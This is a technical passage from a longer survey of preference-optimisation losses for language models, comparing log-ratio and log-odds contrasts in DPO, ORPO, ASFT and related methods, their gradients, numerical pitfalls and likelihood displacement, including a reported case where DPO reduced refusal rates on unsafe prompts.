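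IPO uses the same contrast as DPO but replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. ASFT, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed, scores the two responses separately. Apart from a supervised fine-tuning term, its loss simplifies to

−log p(W) − log(1 − p(L)).

The second term is meant to lower the likelihood of the rejected response. In the 100-token example, it is 0.46 with length-normalised likelihoods, close to the first term's 0.50. With whole-response likelihoods, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the loss would amount to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response.

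Wang and colleagues write the ASFT formulas with the plain response probability, and their sample code takes log-probabilities as inputs but doesn't specify whether to sum or average them. The table follows Gorbatovski and colleagues, who list ASFT as length-normalised. Implementing the published formula literally would give a very different method. Wang and colleagues also argue that the loss adjusts both responses in a balanced way because (1 − p(L))/p(W) approaches 1 during training, but for the whole-response likelihoods in the example, this ratio is about 5 × 10²¹.

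### Whether ORPO's odds are odds

Hong and colleagues explain that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate a response than not to generate it. This would be correct if P were the whole-response likelihood, but they define P through the average log-likelihood, which makes it G. For W in the 100-token example, G/(1 − G) is 1.54. If these were the odds of generating W, the model would write that exact text 61% of the time, but the actual chance is about 2 in 10²². Gorbatovski and colleagues note that a length-normalised likelihood is not strictly a probability, but they also describe ORPO's score as the odds of generating a response versus not generating it.

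Neither the length-normalised likelihood of a response, G, nor 1 − G is the probability of an event. Suppose a model always writes two tokens, each equally likely to be X or Y. Each of the four possible responses has a likelihood of 0.25, so the odds of writing any particular one are 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. But G is 0.5 for each response, so G/(1 − G) gives "odds" of 1. The four values of G add up to 2, and 1 − G is 0.5 although the chance of writing one of the other three responses is 0.75.

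The closest valid reading of G/(1 − G) is as the odds for a single token. If every token in a response had probability G, this ratio would be the odds that the model produces the response's next token rather than another. But real responses mix predictable and unpredictable tokens, and the log-odds of G are not the average of the tokens' log-odds. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.37, G is 0.61 and its log-odds are 0.43, while the tokens' log-odds average 2.03.

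This objection rules out the usual interpretation of ORPO's odds, but they can still serve as a score. The Bradley–Terry model needs only a number for each response, which need not describe an event. Since log(G/(1 − G)) rises whenever G does, it ranks responses in the same order as SimPO's log G. The two scores differ in how far apart they place responses, because log G cannot exceed 0 while the log-odds grow without limit as G approaches 1.

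More precisely, Zhao and colleagues show that when W and L have similar length-normalised likelihoods, ORPO's margin is approximately their log-ratio multiplied by 1/(1 − G(L)). The multiplier is 1.6 when G(L) is 0.37 and 10 when it is 0.9. ORPO's preference term therefore acts like SimPO without the target γ, but with a larger β for pairs whose rejected response is more predictable. Whether this weighting is desirable depends on how it affects training, and can't be settled by calling the score "odds".

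### Short answers and fixed openings

Whole-response likelihoods can be large when a model has only a few plausible answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, ask a model to judge two texts by replying with the single token A or B. If these are the only possible replies, then P(L) = 1 − P(W). The odds of W are P(W)/P(L) and the odds of L are P(L)/P(W), so

odds ratio = ( P(W)/P(L) )².

Taking logarithms turns the square into a factor of 2. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratio is 1.39 and the difference in log-odds is 2.77. Training with a log-odds contrast at β = 1 is then identical to training with a log-ratio contrast at β = 2, so the choice only changes the scale of the margin.

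With more than two possible answers, the factor varies from pair to pair. It is 1.8 in a multiple-choice question where the model gives 0.6 to W, 0.3 to L and the rest to other options. For whole-response likelihoods, the factor always lies between 1 and 2 because the likelihoods of W and L cannot add up to more than 1. The factor is 5.7 for the length-normalised values of 0.98 and 0.49 from the earlier example. The two contrasts can therefore differ by a factor of more than 2 only with length normalisation.

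Normalisation can matter even for one-word answers if the training code counts the end-of-response token. Suppose this token is practically certain after either answer. The whole-response likelihoods stay at 0.8 and 0.2, but each response now has two tokens, so the length-normalised likelihoods are the square roots, 0.89 and 0.45. The difference in their log-odds is 3.4 times their log-ratio, instead of twice, although the end token carries no information about which answer is better.

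Stock refusals are another exception to the rule that longer responses have tiny likelihoods. A refusal of ten tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a whole-response likelihood of 0.90. Its odds are literally the odds that the model writes this refusal rather than something else. If the refusal is the rejected response and training reduces its likelihood from 0.9 to 0.5, its log-likelihood falls by 0.59 while its log-odds fall by 2.2. A log-odds contrast on whole-response likelihoods would therefore increase much more from this change than a log-ratio contrast would.

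Many refusals share an opening and then vary. The opening also has real odds, because the model can either begin that way or begin differently, but none of the losses in the table scores it separately. Someone monitoring only G could easily overlook a large change in the opening, because length normalisation averages the change over the whole response. Suppose training reduces the probability of a refusal's opening from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the rest of the 100-token response unchanged. The log-likelihood of the whole response falls by 2.2, but the average per token falls by only 0.022, so G drops by about 2%.

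Huang and colleagues try to correct the equal weighting of tokens by giving more weight to those the model attends to when it judges the responses. In one of their datasets, the most heavily weighted token in a preferred response had on average 12% of the total weight, over 30 times an equal share. The words with the highest weights included "Yes", "No" and "False". They reset the first token to an average weight because models attend heavily to initial tokens even when these are unimportant. That is sensible for general chat data, but the first few tokens of a refusal can determine whether the user gets an answer.

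## Choosing the contrast and working out its training signal

Training lowers the loss in many small steps, each using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Two contrasts can rank responses in the same order and still have very different gradients, so the choice between them depends on how strongly each raises the likelihood of W and lowers that of L, at the likelihoods the model gives them.

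### The loss factor and the slope

In the formulas below, p is whichever likelihood the loss uses and s(p) is the score computed from it, such as log p. The margin is m = s(p(W)) − s(p(L)) and the loss is −log σ(m). The gradient follows in three steps:

1. Raising the margin slightly lowers the loss by 1 − σ(m) times the change. This loss factor is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, given the current scores, assigns to the wrong preference. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at +2 and 0.88 at −2.
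2. Raising log p slightly raises the score by p · s′(p) times the change, where s′ is the derivative of s. This is the slope.
3. Multiplying the two gives the push on each response, meaning how much the loss falls per unit of change in its log-likelihood:

push on W (upwards) = (1 − σ(m)) × slope at p(W)

push on L (downwards) = (1 − σ(m)) × slope at p(L)

The loss factor is the same for both responses, so any difference in size between the two pushes comes from the slopes. DPO's reference likelihoods and SimPO's target γ affect the loss factor but don't change the slopes.

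| Score | Formula | Slope | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(1 − p) | 1.01 | 2 | 100 |
| Linear | p | p | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Inverse-linear | −1/p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

The log-odds slope is almost the same as the log slope for unlikely responses and a hundred times larger at a probability of 0.99. The extra factor, 1/(1 − p), amplifies the gradient most when the likelihood is high. Hong and colleagues derive this factor correctly but write that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, which would be true of the inverse-linear score. In the next sentence they correctly describe faster adaptation to preferred responses as the likelihood increases. The error is in the last revision of their preprint, dated 14 March 2024. The same passage also omits a minus sign from the gradient of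 the loss. Software that computes gradients automatically from the loss is unaffected, but anyone who coded the printed gradient by hand would train the model to prefer the rejected responses.

### AlphaPO's family of slopes

Three of the four scores in the table belong to the family in *AlphaPO*, whose slope is βp^(−α). The family includes the log score (α = 0), the linear score (α = −1) and the inverse-linear score (α = 1). The slope is larger for unlikely responses when α is positive and for likely responses when α is negative.

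The loss factor also depends on α, so looking at the slope alone can be misleading. The next table shows the pushes for a pair with length-normalised likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.14 (log-likelihoods of −1 and −2), with β = 1 and γ = 0. The pair is in the right order when W has the higher likelihood.

| α | Right order: push on W | Right order: push on L | Wrong order: push on W | Wrong order: push on L |
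|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 55 | 7.4 |

With α = 2, a pair in the right order has almost no effect on training, while a pair in the wrong order has a very large effect, mostly by raising W. *AlphaPO* proves that as α grows, the gradient vanishes for pairs in the right order and grows without bound for pairs in the wrong order. As α becomes very negative, the gradient vanishes for all pairs.

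No value of α reproduces the log-odds score. Every score in the AlphaPO family has a slope of 1 at p = 1 (before multiplying by β), and the slopes diverge as the likelihood falls. The log-odds score instead matches the log score at low likelihoods and diverges from it as p approaches 1. Changing α therefore mainly affects how training treats unlikely responses, while using log-odds mainly affects how it treats near-certain ones.

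### Pushes under log-odds

For the log-odds contrast, e^m is the odds of W divided by the odds of L, and the slope 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + odds. Writing o(W) and o(L) for the two odds, the pushes are

push on W = o(L) · (1 + o(W)) / (o(W) + o(L))

push on L = o(L) · (1 + o(L)) / (o(W) + o(L)).

For the log-ratio contrast with β = 1, both pushes equal p(L)/(p(W) + p(L)), which lies between 0 and 1. For any β, they cannot exceed β.

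| Likelihoods of W and L | Log-ratio: push on each | Log-odds: push on W | Log-odds: push on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.61 and 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.45 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 and 0.99 | 0.55 | 4.8 | 96 |

As the likelihood of W approaches 1, its slope grows without limit, but the loss factor shrinks just as fast. The push on W therefore approaches o(L), which is 4 when p(L) is 0.8 and 0.11 when p(L) is 0.1. As the likelihood of L approaches 1, the loss factor also approaches 1, so it doesn't offset L's growing slope, and the push against L grows roughly as 1/(1 − p(L)).

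The log-odds contrast equals the log-ratio plus log((1 − p(L))/(1 − p(W))). If the log-likelihoods of W and L both rise by the same small amount, the log-ratio stays the same, but the log-odds contrast grows when W is already more likely than L and shrinks when L is more likely. Training on log-odds therefore adds an incentive to raise both likelihoods together once W is more likely, and to lower both while L is more likely.

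### From likelihoods to logits

A push of 96 sounds as if it would destabilise training, but a model does not adjust log-likelihoods directly. For each possible next token it computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z is one token's logit and S is the sum of e^(logit) over all the other tokens, then

p = e^z / (e^z + S), so log(p/(1 − p)) = z − log S.

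Raising the logit z by a small amount raises log p by only 1 − p times as much. At p = 0.99, log p rises by a hundredth of the increase in z, which is the usual saturation of a confident softmax. The log-odds rise by exactly as much as z, because their slope with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p), which cancels the factor 1 − p.

For a one-token L at 0.99 and a W at 0.8 (as length-normalised likelihoods), the log-odds push on L's logit is 0.96, while the log-ratio push is 0.0055. Neither gradient explodes, but the log-ratio hardly moves the near-certain token, while log-odds move it about as fast as any other.

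Under a log-ratio, saturation need not affect the first token where W and L differ. Both candidates for that token come from the same softmax, so the normaliser cancels and the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The cancellation is exact with whole-response likelihoods, or with length-normalised ones if the responses are equally long. After that token, the two responses have different contexts and therefore separate softmaxes, which can saturate independently. For example, if a stock apology differs from the preferred answer at its first word and is predictable from then on, the log-ratio acts strongly on the first word and weakly on the rest.

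With ORPO's length-normalised likelihood, G, log-odds affect the tokens of a long response unevenly. All the tokens share the factor 1/(1 − G), but each has its own saturation factor, which is 1 minus its probability. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.37, G is 0.61 and the shared factor is 2.5. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.025 for the predictable token and 1.6 for the other, before dividing by the length. Log-odds of G therefore do little to offset saturation for a single predictable token in an otherwise uncertain response. They cancel saturation only when almost every token is predictable. Even then, the pushes on the response's own logits add up to at most the loss factor, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average.

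### When 1 − p rounds to zero

The log-odds contrast can fail numerically when likelihoods are close to 1, which is where it differs most from the log-ratio. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a likelihood p to 1 if it is within about 0.00000003 of 1. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in model training, rounds p to 1 if it is above about 0.998. Then 1 − p is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the log-odds are infinite. If this happens to both responses in a pair, the margin is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the error can spread to all the model's parameters.

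Precision suffers even before that. In bfloat16 the nearest number to 0.995 is about 0.9961, which turns a slope of 200 into 256.

The remedy is to keep ℓ = log p in at least single precision and compute log(1 − p) from it with functions designed for small differences. Near p = 1, the safe form is log(−expm1(ℓ)), where expm1(ℓ) calculates e^ℓ − 1 without first rounding e^ℓ. A cruder fix is to cap p just below 1. This prevents infinities, but the score is flat above the cap, so rejected responses there get no gradient, even though a log-odds contrast is supposed to act on such near-certain responses.

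### How ORPO relates to ASFT

Because σ reverses the log-odds, σ(log(p/(1 − p))) is just p. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this to reduce ASFT's preference loss to the form given earlier, −log p(W) − log(1 − p(L)), and to show that ORPO's adds one term to it:

ORPO = −log p(W) − log(1 − p(L)) + log D,

where D = p(W)(1 − p(L)) + p(L)(1 − p(W)).

(Both formulas leave out the supervised fine-tuning term.) If two independent coins, W and L, land heads with probabilities p(W) and p(L), then D is the probability that exactly one lands heads. ASFT's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that W lands heads and L lands tails. ORPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that outcome given that exactly one coin lands heads.

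Since D is a probability, log D is never positive, so ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this for likelihoods that add up to at most 1, but the condition is unnecessary. This matters in practice because length-normalised likelihoods can add up to more than 1, as 0.9 and 0.8 do.

They also infer that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. This is true at the end point, where W has a likelihood of 1 and L of 0, but reducing ASFT's loss before then doesn't always reduce ORPO's. If the likelihoods of W and L go from 0.01 and 0.001 to 0.5 and 0.3, ASFT's loss falls from 4.6 to 1.05 while ORPO's rises from 0.09 to 0.36. W goes from being ten times as likely as L to less than twice as likely.

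The difference arises because ASFT's push on each response doesn't depend on the other response's likelihood. Its push on W is always 1 and its push on L is always o(L). With W at 0.99 and L at 0.01, ORPO's push on W is only 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the losses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a separate fine-tuning stage and no fine-tuning term in the loss. ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 23.4% and ASFT 16.4%. DPO compares the two responses as ORPO does, but with a log-ratio.

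### Separating scale from shape

Hong and colleagues prefer odds because the log-ratios in their random sample cluster more tightly around zero than the log-odds differences do. They reason that training on log-ratios must therefore drive the two likelihoods further apart to reduce the loss, which would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model still learning the task. The first part of this argument is correct if both contrasts have the same multiplier. When W is 0.6, L must fall to 0.08 to give a log-ratio of 2, but only to 0.17 to give a log-odds difference of 2.

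But the multiplier is adjustable. For two random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, for the log-ratio and π√(2/3), or 2.57, for the log-odds difference. Multiplying the log-ratio by 1.81 makes the spreads equal, and a margin of 2 then requires L to fall only to 0.20. The other setting that Hong and colleagues plot, β = 0.2, shrinks the log-ratio's standard deviation to 0.28 and makes the difference between the methods look even larger.

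After rescaling, the log-ratios and log-odds differences in the sample still differ in the shape of their distributions, though much less than the plot suggests. About 24% of the rescaled log-ratios lie within 0.5 of zero, compared with 17% of the log-odds differences. The sample cannot show which shape trains a better model.

The training experiment by Hong and colleagues has the same problem. With the log-ratio, the log-likelihood of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, whereas with log-odds it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of odds from the effect of a different scale.

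Scale alone can have a large effect. ORPO's original loss has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 percentage points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, the gains were 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT.

With β in the formula, the push is β · (1 − σ(βd)) × slope, where d is the margin before scaling. For two log-ratio pairs with d = +0.5 and d = −0.5, the pushes are 0.38 and 0.62 at β = 1, and 0.07 and 9.9 at β = 10. A larger β therefore strengthens the push on pairs in the wrong order and can almost eliminate it for pairs in the right order. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a hidden form of sample filtering. It cites earlier results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43%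 to 33% when the responses in a pair were close in reward, and raised it from 7% to 31% when they were far apart.

Their own method replaces β with a "ratio" that is neither a probability ratio nor an odds ratio:

( log G(W) − log G(L) ) / | log G(W) + log G(L) |.

The value always lies between −1 and 1, and is 0.33 for likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.37. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the gradient equals the log-ratio's gradient multiplied by 1/|log G(W) + log G(L)|. This multiplier is 0.19 for likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.05, and 3.0 for 0.9 and 0.8. Like log-odds, the method gives more weight to predictable pairs, but it applies the same weight to both responses.

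Fan and colleagues report length-controlled win rates 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's in all four of their settings. These gains can't be attributed to the new contrast alone, because they also replaced the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target and reduced the gradient to nearly zero for pairs beyond that target. When they removed this reduction, the win rate in one setting fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, a much larger change than any of the gains over SimPO.

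### Raw ratios and the penalties behind them

The derivation that turns the KL penalty into DPO's score also works for other penalties. Let z = P/P_ref for a response, and let the penalty be the average of f(z) over the reference model's responses, for some function f. If the best attainable model gives every response a positive likelihood, its rewards satisfy

r = β · f′(z) + a constant for the prompt.

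The KL penalty has f(z) = z log z. Its derivative is log z + 1, which is DPO's score, log z, plus a constant. The chi-squared penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)², whose derivative is z − 1. The two derivatives add up to z + log z, the score used by Huang and colleagues.

The logarithm stays in the loss because, under the chi-squared penalty alone, the best model can give some responses a likelihood of exactly zero, and the equation then no longer links their rewards to their likelihoods. Adding the KL penalty, which produces the logarithm, prevents this. Its weight can be very small without changing the theoretical guarantees, as long as it is above zero.

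The slope of the new score is β(1 + z), compared with β for DPO. It is 2β at the start of training, when z is 1, and 11β for a response that has become ten times as likely. This larger slope helps keep the model close to its starting point, because the score rises faster and the margin reaches its target after a much smaller change in likelihood.

Suppose β is 0.1, W's reward is 1 higher than L's, and L keeps its reference likelihood. DPO reaches the target when W is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as before. With the chi-squared term, z + log z must reach 11, which happens when W is 8.8 times as likely. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to R, Huang and colleagues prove that the best model under their penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty, the bound is about e^(R/β).

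This cap matters most when the reward is wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible responses. In one case of it, the reference model gives 50% to a safe response with a reward of 0.5, 40% to a worthless response, and 5% each to two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless. The training pairs contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward swaps their values. With β = 0.1, DPO's best model writes the worthless rare response 94% of the time and the safe one 6%. With the chi-squared term, the best model writes them 26% and 72% of the time.

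Scale again explains part of this gap. Raising DPO's β to 0.3 gives 31% and 59%, which is much closer. Huang and colleagues therefore construct a harder case in which DPO does not perform comparably at any β. Their guarantee for the new method assumes, among other things, Bradley–Terry preferences and bounded rewards, but it does not depend on choosing a β at which DPO does worse.

Raw ratios computed over whole responses are sensitive to small per-token changes. If each token in a 250-token response gains 0.02 in log-probability, log z is 5 but z is 148, so the raw ratio dominates the score. If each token loses 0.02, log z is −5 and z is 0.007, so the logarithm dominates. Huang and colleagues limit these extremes by clipping the scaled difference between the two responses' scores, which differs from clipping a likelihood ratio in reinforcement learning.

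Choosing another penalty can also make results worse. Swapping the roles of the two models in the KL divergence gives f(z) = −log z and a score of −β/z. Making W more likely can then add at most β to the margin, while making L less likely can add any amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this score on mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average success rate was 28.4%, compared with 32.8% for DPO. All five methods that scored the two responses separately with a different score also did better. Their conclusion that the score is secondary is well supported for log-ratios and log-odds, but this result shows that it does not hold for every score.

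### Whether the preferred response rises

A push on W does not guarantee that W becomes more likely, because the two responses share the model's parameters. Let g(W) and g(L) be the gradients of their log-likelihoods with respect to those parameters. A small training step changes log p(W) in proportion to

slope(W) · |g(W)|² − slope(L) · g(W)·g(L),

where g(W)·g(L) is positive if a change that raises one response tends to raise the other. The loss factor multiplies both terms and so cannot affect the sign. W rises if

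slope(W)/slope(L) > k, where k = g(W)·g(L) / |g(W)|².

*AlphaPO* proves an equivalent condition. The contrast determines the left side, and the model and the pair determine k.

| Contrast | Slope(W)/slope(L) | W at 0.9, L at 0.8 | W at 0.8, L at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | (1 − p(L))/(1 − p(W)) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Linear (α = −1) | p(W)/p(L) | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Inverse-linear (α = 1) | p(L)/p(W) | 0.89 | 1.13 |

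Only the log-odds contrast in this table raises W when k is 1.5 and the pair is in the right order, and only it lowers W when k is 0.7 and the pair is in the wrong order. At likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, the log-odds value is 1.01, so switching from a log-ratio to log-odds would almost never change whether W rises or falls.

The condition describes a single pair at a single step. During training, each update also depends on the other pairs in the batch, and k changes as the model changes, so the formula can identify pairs at risk but cannot replace tracking the likelihoods.

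## Checking which responses gain and lose likelihood

A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's score falls faster. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the log of a run where this happened. The run applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, using 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements. The logged figures are averages over the pairs.

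| Epoch (pass over the data) | log P(W) | log P(L) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference grew elevenfold, but the log-likelihood of W fell by 61, so a typical preferred response became about 10²⁶ times less likely than it was after the first epoch. A thousand epochs is far more than usual, but the log-likelihood of W also falls in runs of ordinary length.

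Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain likelihood are as good as W, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A fall in W's likelihood is therefore a reason to check which responses are gaining likelihood, but it does not prove that training has done harm.

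### What a change of 0.05 is worth

The effect of a given change in likelihood on the margin depends on the contrast and the starting likelihood. The table shows how much a response's score changes when its likelihood rises or falls by 0.05.

| Starting likelihood | Rise: log | Rise: log-odds | Fall: log | Fall: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.41 | +0.46 | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| 0.60 | +0.08 | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
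| 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.75 | −0.06 | −0.46 |

On the log scale, raising W from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.05 to the margin, while lowering L from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 0.69. A log-ratio margin therefore grows only a little when a likely response becomes likelier, but a lot when an unlikely response becomes less likely. For the same change in probability, log-odds change most near 0 and 1 and least near 0.5.

The choice of contrast affects how the margin changes when both responses lose likelihood. Suppose the length-normalised likelihoods of W and L both fall by 0.05. If they start at 0.60 and 0.10, the margin grows by 0.61 under the log-ratio and by 0.54 under log-odds. If they start at 0.90 and 0.60, the log-ratio margin still grows slightly, by 0.03, but the log-odds margin shrinks by 0.26. A log-odds contrast can therefore discourage a joint decline when W is nearly certain, but not in every such case,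 since the log-odds margin grows by 0.28 if the likelihoods start at 0.90 and 0.10.

### When the preferred answer is near its ceiling

Suppose the preferred answer is a single token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.9. Training can raise this to at most 1, which adds log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, to DPO's log-ratio margin before multiplication by β. Any further increase in the margin must come almost entirely from lowering the rejected answer's probability.

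With β = 0.1, a DPO margin of 2 requires a log-ratio margin of 20. If L starts at 0.05, it has to fall to about 10⁻¹⁰, even if W reaches certainty. The loss also does little to keep W high, because if W falls by half, halving L again restores the margin.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradient, which found that DPO tends mainly to lower L and depends strongly on the fine-tuned model it starts from. The ceiling is one reason to expect both, since fine-tuning on preferred responses leaves W less room to rise.

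A log-odds contrast has no such ceiling. Raising W's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the margin, and raising it to 0.999 adds another 2.3. But the loss still pushes W up only weakly when L is already unlikely.

The ceiling matters for one-word answers and predictable stock refusals, but not for most long responses, whose whole-response likelihoods are tiny.

Razin and colleagues tested one-token answers, using prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, so W was usually very likely before DPO began. In each run, they then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in P(W) during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

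| Model | Preferred and rejected | P(W) | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
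| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was fairly harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The much smaller fall in Gemma-2B's "No" was worse because some of the probability went to "Yes". The size of the fall in W is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Razin and colleagues saw similar falls when they left out the fine-tuning stage or replaced DPO with IPO.

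The ceiling explains why W cannot add much to the margin, but not why W falls. The reason lies in how a model computes logits. It multiplies a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by an output vector u for each possible next token. To increase the log-ratio of two one-token answers, training moves the hidden state in the direction u(W) − u(L). W always gains on L, but another token z gains even more than W if

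u(z) · (u(W) − u(L)) > u(W) · (u(W) − u(L)).

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and whatever their output vectors have in common cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement, so "Yes" can lie further along it than "No" does. (Training changes the output vectors too, which Razin and colleagues include in their full analysis.)

### Shared parameters and gradient entanglement

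Longer responses affect each other through all the parameters they share. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. For DPO, whose two slopes are equal, the earlier formula makes the change in log P(W) proportional to |g(W)|² − g(W)·g(L), where g again stands for a gradient. The change in log P(L) is proportional, by the same factor, to g(W)·g(L) − |g(L)|². The difference is |g(W) − g(L)|², which is never negative, so the margin grows even if W becomes less likely. If the overlap g(W)·g(L) is 2, |g(W)|² is 1 and |g(L)|² is 9, then, leaving out the common factor, log P(W) changes by −1 and log P(L) by −7. If the two squared lengths are swapped, log P(W) changes by +7 and log P(L) by +1. The margin grows by 6 in both cases, but W becomes less likely in the first and L becomes more likely in the second,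 which is dangerous if L is a response the model should never give. Yuan and colleagues often found that L had the larger gradient, which leads to both responses becoming less likely.

They tested where the overlap comes from by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. W rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", fell when both continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while the gradients for the words the two responses shared were closely aligned.

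In Yuan and colleagues' theoretical account, the upward and downward pushes on identical words don't cancel, because the model predicts the shared words more confidently after the preferred label than after the rejected one. A less confident prediction has a larger gradient, so the downward push from L outweighs the upward push from W. A long shared ending can therefore lower the likelihood of W even if training raises the likelihood of the one word that distinguishes it from L.

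The one-token result seems to contradict that of Razin and colleagues, but the conditions differed. Yuan and colleagues also prove that W rises for one-token responses, assuming that training changes only the output layer and that the model starts out evenly split between several tokens. In the runs by Razin and colleagues, the hidden states could change and W was usually near its maximum. Displacement can therefore still occur with one-token responses.

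Razin and colleagues also devised a way to find risky pairs before training. Their CHES score (for centered hidden embedding similarity) is

H(W)·H(L) − |H(W)|²,

where H is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts a response's tokens. It has the same form as the condition for W to fall, g(W)·g(L) − |g(W)|² > 0, but needs only one forward pass per response and no gradients. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. In UltraFeedback, the higher the scores, the more W fell, and W rose in the sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict which sets would suffer displacement.

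Their most serious case involved refusals. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench and labelled refusals as preferred. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, also reduced the refusal rate.

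Adding a fine-tuning term for W prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the extra term did, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. This is good evidence that choosing the right pairs can matter more than correcting the loss, though it comes from two small models and a dataset with an unusually high share of near-identical pairs.

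Pairs can also affect one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on one pair raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to W, and when there were many pairs, updates from one interfered with related responses in others. Displacement is most harmful where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

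### What the contrast adds

If the responses shared no parameters, their gradients would not overlap, and both the log-ratio and log-odds contrasts would raise W. The choice of contrast affects only how much the gradients can overlap before W falls, and whether the margin grows when both likelihoods fall.

When W has a likelihood of 0.9 and L has 0.05, the condition given earlier lets W withstand 9.5 times as much overlap under log-odds as under a log-ratio. In theory, this protects near-certain preferred answers, but Razin and colleagues left testing ORPO for future work. Length normalisation also changes the limit on overlap. Measured with whole-response gradients, SimPO's limit is DPO's times the length of L divided by the length of W. This helps W when L is longer, as it often is in pairs with high CHES scores.

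Yuan and colleagues compared methods by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. The likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected summaries fell under DPO, and their average log-likelihoods per token fell under SimPO. The preferred summary's likelihood rose under all four methods that include a separate term for raising it.

**DPO-Shift.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, changed DPO's contrast by multiplying the rejected response's term by a factor f:

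β · ( log( P(W)/P_ref(W) ) − f · log( P(L)/P_ref(L) ) ).

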